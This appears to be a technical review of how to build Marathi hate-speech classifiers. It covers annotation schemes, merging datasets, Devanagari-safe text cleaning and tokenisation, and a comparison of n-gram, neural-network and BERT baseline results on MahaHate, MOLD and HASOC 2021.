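Other datasets record the annotators' reasons. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had three people per language mark each word that made a post hateful, in 6,004 Hindi and 4,492 Telugu posts. These words are called rationales. In one Hindi example, the writer invites anyone offended to comment and adds that dogs are allowed to bark. The annotators marked the words for "dogs" and "bark" and an idiom for taking offence. The language models tested picked out "dogs" but missed "bark" and the idiom. Rationales can thus show when a classifier gives the right label for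 a poor reason, such as reacting to every mention of a dog.

Agreement on the marked words was 61% to 80% at first. Rehman and colleagues then gave the annotators more guidance and had them relabel the data, which raised overall kappa to 0.83 for Hindi and 0.81 for Telugu. These kappa figures measure how well people apply a rule after coaching, not how often they would independently pick the same words. They may also be inflated if the calculation includes harmless posts, where every word automatically counts as unmarked and agreement requires no judgement.

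Mixed-language posts make rationales harder to use. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) covers BullySent, a set of 6,436 posts in mixed Hindi and English in which annotators marked words as rationales. The paper notes that inconsistent spelling makes it harder to match the model's rationales to the annotators'. When annotators marked different words, the researchers kept every word that anyone had marked, which preserves minority opinions but also any careless marking.

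Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) handled disagreement differently in *GENDIS*, publishing every annotator's label. They collected 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria and had three people from the same country label each comment. The annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender, then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally, with "unsure" as a fourth option. They saw only the comment's text, without the video title or surrounding comments.

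For India, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with any number of annotators, was 0.80 for the first question and 0.83 for the second. For Nigeria, it was 0.54 and 0.49. Among comments that most annotators considered gender-related, the three annotators for each country failed to reach a majority on the second question in 1% of Indian cases and 19% of Nigerian ones. The Nigerian disputes included phrases such as "man must hustle", which one reader might take as a description and another as a stereotype. With only three annotators per country, the difference between countries could reflect the choice of annotators as much as the comments.

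The two-step design also separates neutral and positive mentions of a group from posts that don't mention it. In a random sample of comments from the three countries, 67% of the gender-related comments with an agreed label were neutral, 18% were negative and 16% were positive. A scheme that labels only harm would put praise for women in the same class as a comment about cricket, and a classifier could more easily learn to treat any mention of women as a sign of harm. The two-step design would also work for caste or religion in Marathi.

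Keeping individual labels takes almost no extra work, since the annotators have already produced them. Nine of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey instead exclude posts on which annotators disagreed, and so lack many of the hard cases a moderator will face.

### Choosing a scheme

A binary scheme is enough for a tool that hides abusive replies from users who don't want to see them, because those users probably don't care whether an insult is aimed at them or at their community. A binary scheme also makes the best use of a small labelling budget, but it can't support a policy that treats hate speech more severely than rudeness.

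MahaHate's four classes suit a site that wants to mask swear words automatically and send other abuse to moderators. They are unsuitable for measuring how common hate speech is, or for any decision with legal consequences, because the hate class covers too much political speech and excludes hate speech that contains swearing.

MOLD 2.0's levels are better for deciding who should handle a post. Attacks on individuals could go to a team that helps victims of harassment, and attacks on groups to reviewers who know the hate speech policy. Those reviewers would still have to separate attacks on a religion or caste from attacks on a government.

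A team starting a new Marathi dataset could avoid much of this by asking annotators separately whether a post is offensive, whether it contains a swear word, whom it attacks, and on what grounds. Wang and colleagues call this a parallel structure and found it in only seven datasets. The annotations for a hateful tweet with a swear word would then record both the hate and the swearing, and the team could derive a binary label, a MOLD 2.0 label or something close to a MahaHate label from the answers. However, each tweet would take longer to annotate, and each question would need its own agreement check.

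### What merging loses

Because there is so little labelled Marathi data, researchers can combine datasets, usually by reducing all the labels to two classes. Gaikwad and colleagues did this when they used Bengali data to help train a Marathi classifier, merging "overtly aggressive" and "covertly aggressive" into one offensive class. This is a reasonable approximation for finding abuse in general, and MahaHate's three abusive classes can be merged with MOLD's offensive class in the same way.

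Rehman and colleagues combined Hindi data from HASOC 2020 and 2021 and called the two classes "hate" and "not hate". HASOC's positive class merges hate speech with insults to individuals and plain swearing, so "hate" is too narrow a name for what a model learns from it.

Merging the datasets at a finer level is worse. MahaHate's hate class doesn't match MOLD 2.0's group label, though the two look similar. Hateful tweets with swear words come under the group label in MOLD 2.0 but are classed as profane in MahaHate. MahaHate doesn't record which of its 6,250 profane tweets attack a group, so no conversion rule can fix this, and someone would have to read those tweets again.

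The same label may mean different things in different datasets. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators relabel existing English, French and Greek datasets under a single definition of hate speech, and found generally low agreement with the original labels. The English and French datasets seemed to use a narrower definition, while the Greek one, built for offensive language, flagged more posts. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which training on one dataset and testing on another lowered performance by more than 30%, though differences in topic and sampling probably contributed too.

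Before combining the datasets, the team can run a small check in which the same annotators relabel a few hundred tweets from each, using one set of definitions. If the new labels match the old ones about as well as the annotators agree with each other, merging is probably safe. If one dataset matches much worse, the team can relabel it, use it only for the binary task, or leave it out.

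## Cleaning social-media text

Most teams clean, or preprocess, the labelled posts before training a classifier. A light pipeline replaces user names and links with placeholders and leaves the rest of the text almost intact. A heavy one also deletes hashtags, emojis, digits, punctuation and common words. Teams must clean new posts in the same way when the classifier is in use.

Take this invented tweet:

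@abc_123 हे लोक माणसं नाहीत, ४२० आहेत! 🐍 #गद्दार https://t.co/xyz

It means "These people aren't human beings, they're 420s!", followed by a snake emoji and the hashtag "traitor". In India, "420" is slang for a swindler because Section 420 of the former penal code covered cheating.

| After cleaning | Light pipeline | Heavy pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| User name and link | @USER हे लोक माणसं नाहीत, ४२० आहेत! 🐍 #गद्दार URL | हे लोक माणसं नाहीत, ४२० आहेत! 🐍 #गद्दार |
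| Hashtag and emoji | @USER हे लोक माणसं नाहीत, ४२० आहेत! 🐍 गद्दार URL | हे लोक माणसं नाहीत, ४२० आहेत! |
| Digits and punctuation | No change | हे लोक माणसं नाहीत आहेत |
| Stop words | No change | लोक माणसं |

If the stop-word list contains the Marathi for "these", "are" and "are not", the heavy pipeline reduces the tweet to "people human beings". The tweet is still labelled hateful, so a model trained on this text would learn that two harmless words are signs of hate.

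### Duplicates, user names and links

Retweets and copied messages give one text extra weight in training, and they inflate the test score if copies appear in both the training and test sets. An exact comparison misses copies that differ only in a link or a user name. It is better to compare heavily cleaned temporary copies of the tweets, then keep the original text of one tweet from each group of matches. Some teams also duplicate tweets on purpose. Ranasinghe and colleagues, for example, describe a HASOC 2022 team that repeated offensive tweets to balance the classes. Repeating tweets is safe only after the test set has been split off.

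Velankar and colleagues said they would remove user mentions from the public version of MahaHate to protect privacy. A placeholder such as "@USER" hides the name just as well and still shows that the tweet addresses someone. With either method, someone could still trace a tweet by searching for its remaining text.

The organisers of HASOC 2022 suggested that keeping "@USER" in tweets helps a classifier find targeted insults. The team satlab, which seems to have kept it, came second at telling targeted from untargeted tweets, with an F1 of 0.915, and first at identifying the type of target. Ranasinghe and colleagues also credited satlab's character n-grams, which could pick up pronouns. They named two teams that had removed user names. One entered only the first task, finding offensive tweets. The other, irlab@iitbhu, scored 0.535 on targeted insults, but it used an entirely different model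 and had also removed punctuation and emojis. The suggestion is plausible, but nobody tested it by running the same model with and without "@USER".

A placeholder also hides whether the account belongs to a private person or a political party. A team that needs this distinction could use separate placeholders for the two.

Shortened links are nearly random strings, so replacing them all with one placeholder loses little information. In MahaHate, a model could still learn to treat the placeholder as a sign of a harmless tweet if the public figures who supplied the harmless tweets post more links than other people.

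### Hashtags and emojis

Hashtags often contain the insult, as #chinesevirus does. Many run several words together, so a program has to split them before a model can use the words. *One to rule them all* (Bhatia, Bhotia and colleagues, 2021) used a tool that turns #hogicongresskijeet into "hogi congress ki jeet", Hindi for "Congress will win".

The NeuralSpace team's system for HASOC 2021 separated hashtags and emojis from the rest of the tweet. It converted the text, the hashtags and the emojis into separate lists of numbers, called vectors, then joined these for the final classification. For emojis it used both a written description and emoji2vec, a set of vectors learned from the official descriptions of 1,661 emojis. A written description alone can omit what an emoji is used to mean. "Folded hands", for example, doesn't indicate that the emoji can express thanks or an apology. *Leveraging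 Multilingual Transformers for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) had used a similar design at HASOC 2020.

NeuralSpace came first in the finer Hindi task, with a macro-F1 of 0.5603 against 0.5586 for the runner-up. Mandl and colleagues concluded that ignoring emojis and hashtags might not always be the right approach. Encoding them may have helped NeuralSpace, but the result doesn't show that it did, because Bhatia and colleagues' results table includes no version of the same system without them. The table compares only different pre-trained models and training languages. Training on English and Hindi together, rather than on Hindi alone, raised their score on this task by 0.016, about nine times the winning margin.

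Kadam, Goel and colleagues (2021), who entered the same competition, found in *Battling Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* that their models did better without hashtags. Converting emojis to text slightly lowered the models' scores for detecting hateful or offensive tweets but helped them sort these tweets into hate, offensive and profane. The paper gives no figures for either finding.

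The value of a hashtag also depends on how a team collected its dataset. Gaikwad and colleagues found some of MOLD's harmless tweets by searching for #Marathi, so keeping that hashtag could raise a model's score on MOLD but not on other tweets.

Counting a dataset's emojis before building anything to handle them can show whether the work is needed. *Hindi/Bengali Sentiment Analysis Using Transfer Learning and Joint Dual Input Learning* (2022) found only two in a Hindi hate speech dataset of 4,665 tweets, so how they were handled made no difference there.

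### Digits and punctuation

Most numbers are of little use for detecting abuse, but deleting them all can remove insults such as "420". Punctuation matters for masked swear words. Deleting the asterisks turns "f\*\*k" into "fk", and replacing them with spaces leaves two separate letters. The profane examples in the MahaHate paper are masked in the same way. Exclamation marks can also convey tone. Kadam and colleagues removed punctuation from their tweets, but for English they first recorded the question and exclamation marks as separate features.

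### How cleaning damages Devanagari

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, encodes a Devanagari word as a sequence of consonants, vowels and signs. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") has six characters: three consonants, two vowel signs and a virama, the sign that joins न and द without a vowel between them. Unicode classes the vowel signs and the virama as marks, not letters. Some cleaning tools delete marks because in English they are mostly accents that can be dropped.

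A common cleaning filter keeps only "word characters", which programmers write as \w. A Python user, nlmiles (2007), reported that this pattern split Devanagari words. In a later test in the same discussion, it matched only the first of the six characters in हिन्दी. The Python 3.14 documentation still defines word characters as letters, digits and the underscore, so the fault remains. A filter that deletes everything else reduces हिन्दी to हनद, as a PanLex presentation on Indian scripts also shows.

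Accent stripping does less damage but is harder to notice. Gorman and Pinter (2025), in *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, describe the usual method, which deletes every mark that Unicode classes as "nonspacing". This category includes the virama and the signs for *e* and *u*, but not those for *i* and *o*. Applying the two rules to some common words gives:

| Word | Only letters kept | Nonspacing marks deleted |
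|---|---|---|
| हिन्दी (Hindi) | हनद | हिनदी |
| नाही (no, not) | नह | नाही |
| तो (he) | त | तो |
| ती (she) | त | ती |
| ते (they) | त | त |
| तू (you) | त | त |

The word-character filter turns all four pronouns into the same letter. Accent stripping merges only "they" and "you", but this can still make an attack on a group indistinguishable from an insult to the reader.

Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* says that the BERT text normaliser converts text to lower case by default, and that it also strips accents when it does so unless the user specifies otherwise. Lowercasing has no effect on Marathi because Devanagari has no capital letters, but accent stripping removes vowel signs. In a user report, *BERT WordPiece Tokenizer*, the Hindi words अपने ("own") and में ("in") came out as अपन and म. The user found the same fault in all the "uncased" (lower-casing) pre-trained tokenisers.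 Weights & Biases' *Training Devanagari Language Models on TPU using Hugging Face and PyTorch* calls it essential to turn accent stripping off.

Missing vowel signs may have affected published scores. Bhatia and colleagues' paper links to the uncased version of multilingual BERT. On Marathi, it scored slightly lower than a smaller, cased version of the same model: 0.827 against 0.835 with Marathi training data, and 0.846 against 0.851 with training data from all three languages. Smaller versions usually do slightly worse, so the missing vowel signs may have caused the difference, though the gaps are small enough to be chance.

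Storchaka (2017), in *\b reports false-positives in Indic strings involving combining marks*, recommends the add-on Python module regex for the word-character fault. In the 2013 test, regex matched all six characters of हिन्दी. Alternatively, a filter can delete unwanted characters instead of keeping only approved ones. Running हिन्दी, नाही and तू through the whole pipeline, including the tokeniser, is a quick way to check for either fault.

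### One word, several encodings

The same visible word can also be stored in different ways. Hindi ढ़ can be a single character or ढ followed by a separate dot. Gorman and Pinter found both versions of बाढ़ ("flood") in one professionally prepared Hindi dataset. A program treats them as different words unless it applies Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent sequences to a standard one. When Gorman and Pinter normalised this dataset and retrained a grammar parser, its score rose from 87.09 to 87.38. The gain is small, but normalisation takes almost no effort. It should come before any step that compares words, including the search for duplicates.

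Marathi rarely uses these dotted letters, but it has a similar problem that normalisation doesn't solve. The *r* in दऱ्या ("valleys") can be stored as the letter ऱ, or as an ordinary र with a virama and an invisible character called a zero-width joiner. If a cleaning tool deletes the joiner, the second version becomes दर्या, which means "sea". Gorman and Pinter note that the joiner is missing from the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual language model, presumably because a cleaning program had removed it from the training data. A Marathi pipeline should therefore keep the joiner, or convert the second version to ऱ before removing invisible characters.

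Typing errors add more variants. Feedback published by the Unicode Consortium in 2026 describes vowel letters assembled from parts, repeated vowel signs and signs typed in the wrong order. Standard normalisation doesn't correct these, so a team needs its own replacement rules for the common ones.

### Stop words

Stop words are common words, such as "the" and "is", that are supposed to carry little meaning. Lists of them often include words that matter for detecting abuse. The English list in TIBCO's *Stop Words* contains "no", "not", "he", "she", "they" and "them". Lightrun reposted a request for a Marathi list that includes the inflected forms of pronouns.

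Removing a negation can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and removing pronouns can hide the target. Velankar and colleagues noted that attacks on individuals in MahaHate typically used singular phrases. Without pronouns, a model has less information to distinguish those tweets from attacks on groups. Published stop-word lists can also contain mistakes. *Chapter 3 Stop words* mentions English lists that include "computer" and "cry", and advises checking any list before use.

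In *Curating Stopwords in Marathi*, Chavan, Patil and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 400 stopwords. They divided 24.8 million Marathi sentences into 20 parts and scored each word by TF-IDF, which is low for words that appear almost everywhere. Of the 5,000 lowest-scoring words in each part, 2,297 were common to all 20. Three native speakers then judged whether removing each word changed the meaning of a sentence, and a word was left off the list if at least two said it did. This test should exclude negations, but a team using the list should still check it for them.

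Chavan and colleagues also tested stop-word removal with MahaBERT, a BERT model adapted to Marathi. It raised accuracy from 83.1% to 83.7% on sentiment classification, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. On news articles, accuracy changed by 0.04 percentage points, and the paper's text and table differ on whether it was a gain or a loss. The sentiment gain may be due to chance because they report only one figure for each setting, and neither task involves hate speech.

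### Tokenisation

Tokenisation splits the cleaned text into units for the model. A word n-gram model uses whole words, so each inflected form of a Marathi word is a separate feature. Pre-trained models use subwords. In an example from Weights & Biases, a tokeniser trained on Marathi splits बोलण्यांतील ("in the speech of") into बोल, ण्यांत and ील. The first piece means "speak", so the model can connect the word to other forms of the same verb.

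Character n-grams handle inflection and variant spellings well, but in Devanagari one visible unit can consist of several characters. Satlab used sequences of up to five characters, which is too short to cover हिन्दी, a word of six characters that a reader sees as two or three units. Dwivedi and Gopalan (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Intrinsic Metrics for Tokenizers*, tested a tokeniser that keeps each consonant together with its signs. For Hindi and Marathi, it did better than other popular tokenisers or about as well, but on tasks such as question answering and transliteration rather than hate speech detection. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model can't easily benefit from this, because the model was trained on the units of its own tokeniser.

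### Which steps suit which model

N-gram models generally benefit more from heavy cleaning, because it merges rare variants into features frequent enough to learn from. Pre-trained models learned from full sentences, so text without function words or punctuation differs from their training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of Bangla hate speech, accordingly removed stop words, punctuation and word endings for models based on fastText word vectors, but cleaned text only lightly for pre-trained ones. *Bangla Hate Speech Classification with Fine-tuned Transformer Models* (2025), however, removed emojis, punctuation and stop words even for pre-trained models.

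These are reasonable starting points for Marathi:

| Step | N-gram model | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| User names and links | Use placeholders | Use placeholders |
| Hashtags | Split into words; compare with removal | Split into words; compare with removal |
| Emojis | Keep as separate features | Keep, or describe in words if the tokeniser doesn't know them |
| Digits and punctuation | Remove for word n-grams; keep for character n-grams | Keep |
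| Unicode normalisation | Apply | Apply, in the form used for pre-training |
| Stop words | Remove only after taking negations and pronouns off the list | Keep |

The table is based more on reasoning than on measurement. There appears to be no ablation (an experiment that changes one step at a time) from 2025 or 2026 for hate speech in Marathi or Hindi. Recent Marathi work still treats cleaning as routine. For example, *Robust Marathi Sentiment Analysis using Domain-Adaptive Pre-training and Data Augmentation Approaches* (2026) lists text cleaning and normalisation as preparation for MahaBERT. English results offer little guidance either. *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of individual steps on five Twitter datasets with four types of classifier. The best steps varied with both the dataset and the classifier.

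Testing how each cleaning step affects a model would take little work compared with labelling. *BengaliSent140* (2026) makes this easy for Bengali by supplying each text in three versions: raw, without punctuation and emojis, and with words reduced to their dictionary forms. The public version of MahaHate keeps its hashtags, emojis and links, although Velankar and colleagues removed them for their baselines. A team could therefore train the same model on MahaHate with and without each of these, repeating every run several times to separate real differences from chance.

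## Training a baseline classifier

A team needs a baseline to judge whether a model that takes more compute is worth using. Researchers have trained three main kinds of baseline on Marathi tweets. In order of increasing compute, they are logistic regression on character n-grams, small neural networks on word vectors, and fine-tuned BERT-type models. Nearly all the published scores date from 2021 and 2022.

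### Character n-grams with logistic regression

*A simple language-agnostic yet strong baseline system for hate speech* (Bestgen, 2021) describes a classifier that uses only the text of the labelled tweets and no knowledge of Marathi. The program splits each tweet into n-grams of one to five characters and keeps those that occur at least twice in the data. It marks n-grams that fall at the start or end of a tweet.

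Take मूर्ख ("fool"), which Unicode stores as five characters. It yields 15 n-grams. In this table, a dotted circle stands in for the missing consonant where an n-gram begins with a sign:

| Length | N-grams |
|---|---|
| 1 | म, ◌ू, र, ◌्, ख |
| 2 | मू, ◌ूर, र्, ◌्ख |
| 3 | मूर, ◌ूर्, र्ख |
| 4 | मूर्, ◌ूर्ख |
| 5 | मूर्ख |

The word मूर्ख ("fool") takes an extra vowel sign when used to address someone, becoming मूर्खा. The longer form contains all 15 n-grams of मूर्ख, so what the classifier learns from one form carries over to the other. Misspellings also share n-grams with the correct spelling. One of the published MahaHate tweets has मुर्खा, with a short *u* instead of a long one. The two spellings yield 20 n-grams each and share 11.

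The program then gives each n-gram in a tweet a BM25 weight, a measure that comes from search engines:

weight = tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl / avgdl)) × log((N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5))

Here tf is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the tweet, dl is the tweet's length and avgdl is the average length. N is the number of tweets, and df is the number that contain the n-gram. Bestgen set k₁ to 2 and b to 0.75. (The paper prints the length ratio as dl / (dl − avgdl), apparently a misprint, since a tweet of average length would then have no weight.)

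The first factor grows with repetition but never reaches 1, so writing an insult ten times doesn't multiply its weight by ten. The second factor gives rare n-grams more weight. If मूर्ख occurs in 20 of MOLD's 1,874 training tweets, its weight in a tweet of average length that uses it once is 1/3 × 4.51, or 1.50. A single letter used once in the same tweet, but found in 900 training tweets, gets 0.03. In a tweet twice as long, the weight of मूर्ख falls to 1.00. Bestgen also tried the simpler TF-IDF weight, (1 + log tf) × log(N / df), but chose BM25 for Marathi after cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing.

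After scaling each tweet's weights so that their squares add up to 1, the program feeds them to logistic regression:

p(offensive) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Each x is the scaled weight of one n-gram, and training finds the coefficients c. An n-gram with a positive coefficient makes the "offensive" label more likely. A penalty on large coefficients reduces overfitting to individual tweets. For Marathi, Bestgen also made errors on offensive tweets count double, because there are fewer offensive tweets than non-offensive ones.

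This system scored a macro-F1 of 0.855 at HASOC 2021, and 0.860 after small adjustments. Bestgen placed fourth with 0.875 by using a different classifier, LightGBM, on the same n-grams. LightGBM adds up the outputs of 1,400 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Bestgen describes it as much slower and harder to tune. Logistic regression alone should score about 0.86, and would have placed 11th of 25.

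The character n-gram classifier learns only from labelled tweets and can't connect two insults with no letters in common. It did less well in English, where Bestgen came 23rd of 56 and competitors had more pre-trained resources. In *Confirming the Effectiveness of a Simple Language-Agnostic Yet Very Strong System*, Bestgen (2022) argues that studies comparing classifiers for Indian languages should include a character n-gram baseline.

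### Neural networks on word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training adjusts the vectors to help predict neighbouring words, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. A network can therefore connect two insults with different spellings. Joshi (2022) explains in *L3Cube-MahaCorpus and MahaBERT* that fastText builds each vector from the word's character n-grams, so even a word missing from the training text gets a vector.

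In *Hate and Offensive Speech Detection in Hindi and Marathi*, Velankar, Patil and colleagues (2021) tested three small networks. They later used nearly the same designs on MahaHate. The convolutional network (CNN) has 300 filters, each covering three neighbouring words at a time. A pooling step keeps the strongest responses, and a second set of filters repeats the process. The LSTM processes the tweet word by word and updates an internal memory with 32 units. The BiLSTM has 300 units and processes the tweet in both directions. In all three networks, one or two more layers convert the result into class probabilities.

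The word vectors can start as random numbers or come from fastText. If they come from fastText, the network can either adjust them during training or leave them fixed. On MOLD's 1,874 training tweets, fixed fastText vectors raised macro-F1 over random ones by 0.06 for the LSTM, 0.07 for the BiLSTM and 0.10 for the CNN. Fixed vectors also beat adjustable ones for the LSTM and BiLSTM, probably because adjustable vectors overfit a small training set.

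The best of these networks, the LSTM with fixed vectors, scored 0.842, while Bestgen's logistic regression scored 0.855 to 0.860 on the same test tweets. Gaikwad and colleagues got 0.840 from an LSTM with different word vectors. A team with little time can reasonably skip these networks.

### Fine-tuning a BERT-type model

A BERT-type model reads the whole tweet at once and produces a vector, h, that represents it. Developers usually take this vector from a marker that the tokeniser puts at the start of the text. Zampieri and colleagues give the formula for the output layer:

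y = softmax(Wh), where softmax(z)ᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

The matrix W has one row per class, so Wh is a list with one score per class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2.0 for "offensive" and 0.5 for "not offensive" become 0.82 and 0.18.

Most teams use similar settings. *Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Transformers for Hate, Offensive, and Profane Content Detection* (Glazkova, Kadantsev and Glazkov, 2021) uses three epochs (passes through the training data), 32 tweets per batch and a learning rate of 0.00002. Zampieri and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs, but 16 tweets per batch. They increased the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training and ended training early if the error on held-back tweets stopped falling.

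Glazkova and colleagues cut off tweets after 64 tokens. This is probably enough for most of MOLD, whose training tweets average 13 words. MahaHate's training tweets average 21 words and run to 93, and tokenisers often split a Marathi word into several tokens, so a limit of 128 would be safer for MahaHate.

Training only the output layer takes much less compute than fine-tuning the whole model, but it lowers accuracy. Velankar, Patil and Joshi (2022) tested this with MahaBERT in *Mono vs Multilingual BERT for Hate Speech Detection and Text Classification*. On the four-class version of MahaHate, accuracy fell from 0.802 to 0.580, below every CNN and LSTM they tested. On the HASOC 2021 data, it fell from 0.883 to 0.824.

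### Results on MahaHate

These are the accuracies that Velankar and colleagues published with the dataset in 2022, in ascending order of the two-class score:

| Model | Two classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random vectors | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| BiLSTM, random vectors | 0.858 | 0.699 |
| LSTM, adjustable fastText | 0.860 | 0.691 |
| BiLSTM, adjustable fastText | 0.860 | 0.664 |
| IndicBERT | 0.865 | 0.711 |
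| CNN, adjustable fastText | 0.866 | 0.710 |
| LSTM, fixed fastText | 0.869 | 0.751 |
| CNN, fixed fastText | 0.870 | 0.751 |
| BiLSTM, fixed fastText | 0.870 | 0.761 |
| CNN, random vectors | 0.880 | 0.703 |
| MahaALBERT | 0.883 | 0.764 |
| XLM-R | 0.894 | 0.787 |
| MahaRoBERTa | 0.902 | 0.803 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.903 | 0.783 |
| MahaBERT | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The two-class scores are close together. MahaBERT beats the worst LSTM by 0.052 and the best CNN by 0.029. That CNN started from random vectors, which contradicts the paper's statement that fixed fastText vectors did best in both tasks. With four classes, however, fixed vectors raised every network's score by 0.05 to 0.07 over random ones.

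The table has no n-gram baseline, although simple word features should do well on MahaHate because of its search words and profanity rule. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.909 requires a pre-trained model.

L3Cube, the Pune group behind MahaHate and the "Maha" models, has released the two-class MahaBERT classifier, so a team can use it without any training. The model card, L3Cube's *MahaHate-BERT*, lists the two labels as "hate" and "not". The "hate" label includes personal insults and plain swearing.

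### Results on MOLD and at HASOC 2021

HASOC 2021 used MOLD's own division into training and test tweets, so scores from several papers are directly comparable. All of these are macro-F1 on the same 625 tweets, after training on Marathi alone:

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.749 | Gaikwad and colleagues |
| Random forest on words | 0.769 | Gaikwad and colleagues |
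| LSTM, fixed fastText | 0.842 | Velankar and colleagues, 2021 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.848 | Velankar and colleagues, 2021 |
| Logistic regression on character n-grams | 0.860 | Bestgen, 2021 |
| IndicBERT | 0.869 | Velankar and colleagues, 2021 |
| LightGBM on character n-grams | 0.875 | Bestgen, 2021 |
| Five LaBSE models combined | 0.881 | Glazkova and colleagues |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.885 | Gaikwad and colleagues |
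| XLM-R large | 0.910 | Gaikwad and colleagues |

Gaikwad and colleagues' table overstates the advantage of pre-trained models because its support vector machine (SVM) used whole words, which made it a weak baseline. XLM-R beat that SVM by 0.16, but its lead over a classifier using character n-grams is 0.05, or less than 0.04 with LightGBM.

Two teams tested multilingual BERT, and their scores differ by 0.037, which is more than most gaps between neighbouring models in the table. The Pune group's own results also vary. On these tweets, it reported accuracies of 0.880 for IndicBERT and 0.860 for multilingual BERT in 2021, but 0.870 and 0.875 in 2022, reversing their order.

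The HASOC ranking has the same problem. According to Mandl and colleagues, the winner scored 0.914 with XLM-R large, after training it on Hindi. The next nine teams scored between 0.865 and 0.881, and the last of the 25 scored 0.539. With 625 test tweets, each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.03, so the order from second to tenth place is weak evidence of which system is better. Each team could also submit five sets of predictions and count only the best, which tends to inflate scores slightly. BIU, a second team that relied on n-grams, came sixth with 0.870, so Bestgen's result was not a fluke.

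XLM-R comes in two sizes, and the winner's use of the larger one may explain much of its lead. The smaller version scored 0.839 when Glazkova and colleagues tested it on held-out training tweets. LaBSE, a multilingual model designed to represent whole sentences, scored 0.878, so they used it instead. For the competition, they fine-tuned five copies and averaged their probabilities, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs.

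The models rank differently again on MOLD 2.0, whose test set has 510 tweets. In 2022, Zampieri and colleagues reported scores of 0.85 for IndicBERT, 0.84 for XLM-R large, 0.82 for multilingual BERT, 0.81 for the best CNN and 0.74 for an SVM on words. IndicBERT was the worst BERT-type model on MahaHate, so a team can't safely choose a model from its rank on one dataset.

### Are monolingual models better?

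The results in Velankar, Patil and Joshi's 2022 paper and the MahaHate paper don't support their general claim that Marathi models outperform multilingual ones. On two-class MahaHate, multilingual BERT (0.903) narrowly beat MahaRoBERTa (0.902) and clearly beat MahaALBERT (0.883). On the HASOC data, MahaALBERT had an accuracy of 0.866, below both multilingual BERT and IndicBERT. The group's 2021 paper also found IndicBERT slightly ahead of a different Marathi RoBERTa model.

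The "monolingual" models in the 2022 papers also began as multilingual models. Joshi created MahaBERT, MahaALBERT and MahaRoBERTa by further training multilingual BERT, IndicBERT and the smaller XLM-R, respectively, on a Marathi corpus of 752 million tokens, mostly news. Comparing each model with the one it came from is more informative because it isolates the effect of the extra Marathi text.

For this comparison, the best evidence comes from Gokhale, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Love Not Hate*. They compared MuRIL, Google's model for 17 Indian languages, with the second version of MahaBERT, which *L3Cube-MahaSTS* (2025) describes as MuRIL trained further on Marathi. The table shows the change in accuracy for each pair:

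| Before and after further training on Marathi | MahaHate, two classes | MahaHate, four classes | HASOC 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, MahaBERT | +0.006 | +0.020 | +0.008 |
| IndicBERT, MahaALBERT | +0.018 | +0.053 | −0.004 |
| XLM-R, MahaRoBERTa | +0.008 | +0.016 | +0.028 |
| MuRIL, MahaBERT-v2 | +0.012 | +0.017 | +0.024 |

Eleven of the 12 changes are gains, so further training on Marathi probably helps, but most of the gains are small. If the two-class test set was the 3,750 tweets that Gokhale and colleagues used, MahaBERT's advantage of 0.006 amounts to about 22 tweets.

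Fine-tuning results also vary by chance, because the output layer starts from random numbers and the tweets arrive in random order. Neither 2022 paper by Velankar and colleagues mentions repeated runs. Gokhale and colleagues ran each model five times with different random seeds and reported the mean, which makes the last row the most reliable. They didn't report how much the five runs varied, so even in that row we can't calculate whether a gap of 0.012 is larger than chance would produce.

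More recent results on other Marathi tasks are similar. In *MahaParaphrase* (2025), where models judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, MahaBERT scored 88.7, compared with 87.1 for the better of two IndicBERT versions and 86.9 for MuRIL. Some researchers are now more careful about such margins. *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity* (2026) found two models 0.001 apart on Marathi and declined to call either better without uncertainty estimates.

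### Pre-training on tweets and on hateful tweets

Joshi's corpus is mostly news, which differs a lot from tweets. Gokhale and colleagues therefore trained MahaBERT-v2 further on 40 million Marathi tweets, hiding 15% of the tokens for the model to predict, and called the result MahaTweetBERT.

They also tested an idea from English. Earlier studies had improved BERT by pre-training it on abusive posts, but had not checked whether harmless posts from the same platform would have worked as well. Gokhale and colleagues ran an existing MahaHate classifier over the 40 million tweets and picked the million it rated most hateful and the million it rated least hateful. They added a random million for comparison. These are the mean macro-F1 scores after fine-tuning:

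| Extra pre-training | MahaHate, two classes | MahaHate, four classes | HASOC 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MahaBERT-v2) | 0.8975 | 0.7955 | 0.8676 |
| 40 million tweets | 0.8993 | 0.7971 | 0.8763 |
| 1 million most hateful | 0.8947 | 0.7849 | 0.8753 |
| 1 million random | 0.8952 | 0.7915 | 0.8671 |
| 1 million least hateful | 0.8957 | 0.7888 | 0.8652 |

Pre-training on all 40 million tweets gave the best score on all three tests, but the gain on MahaHate was only 0.002, and none of the one-million-tweet sets helped there. On HASOC 2021, the hateful one-million-tweet set did almost as well as the full set. This is the only result that favours hateful pre-training, and it may be due to MOLD's many curse words or to chance.

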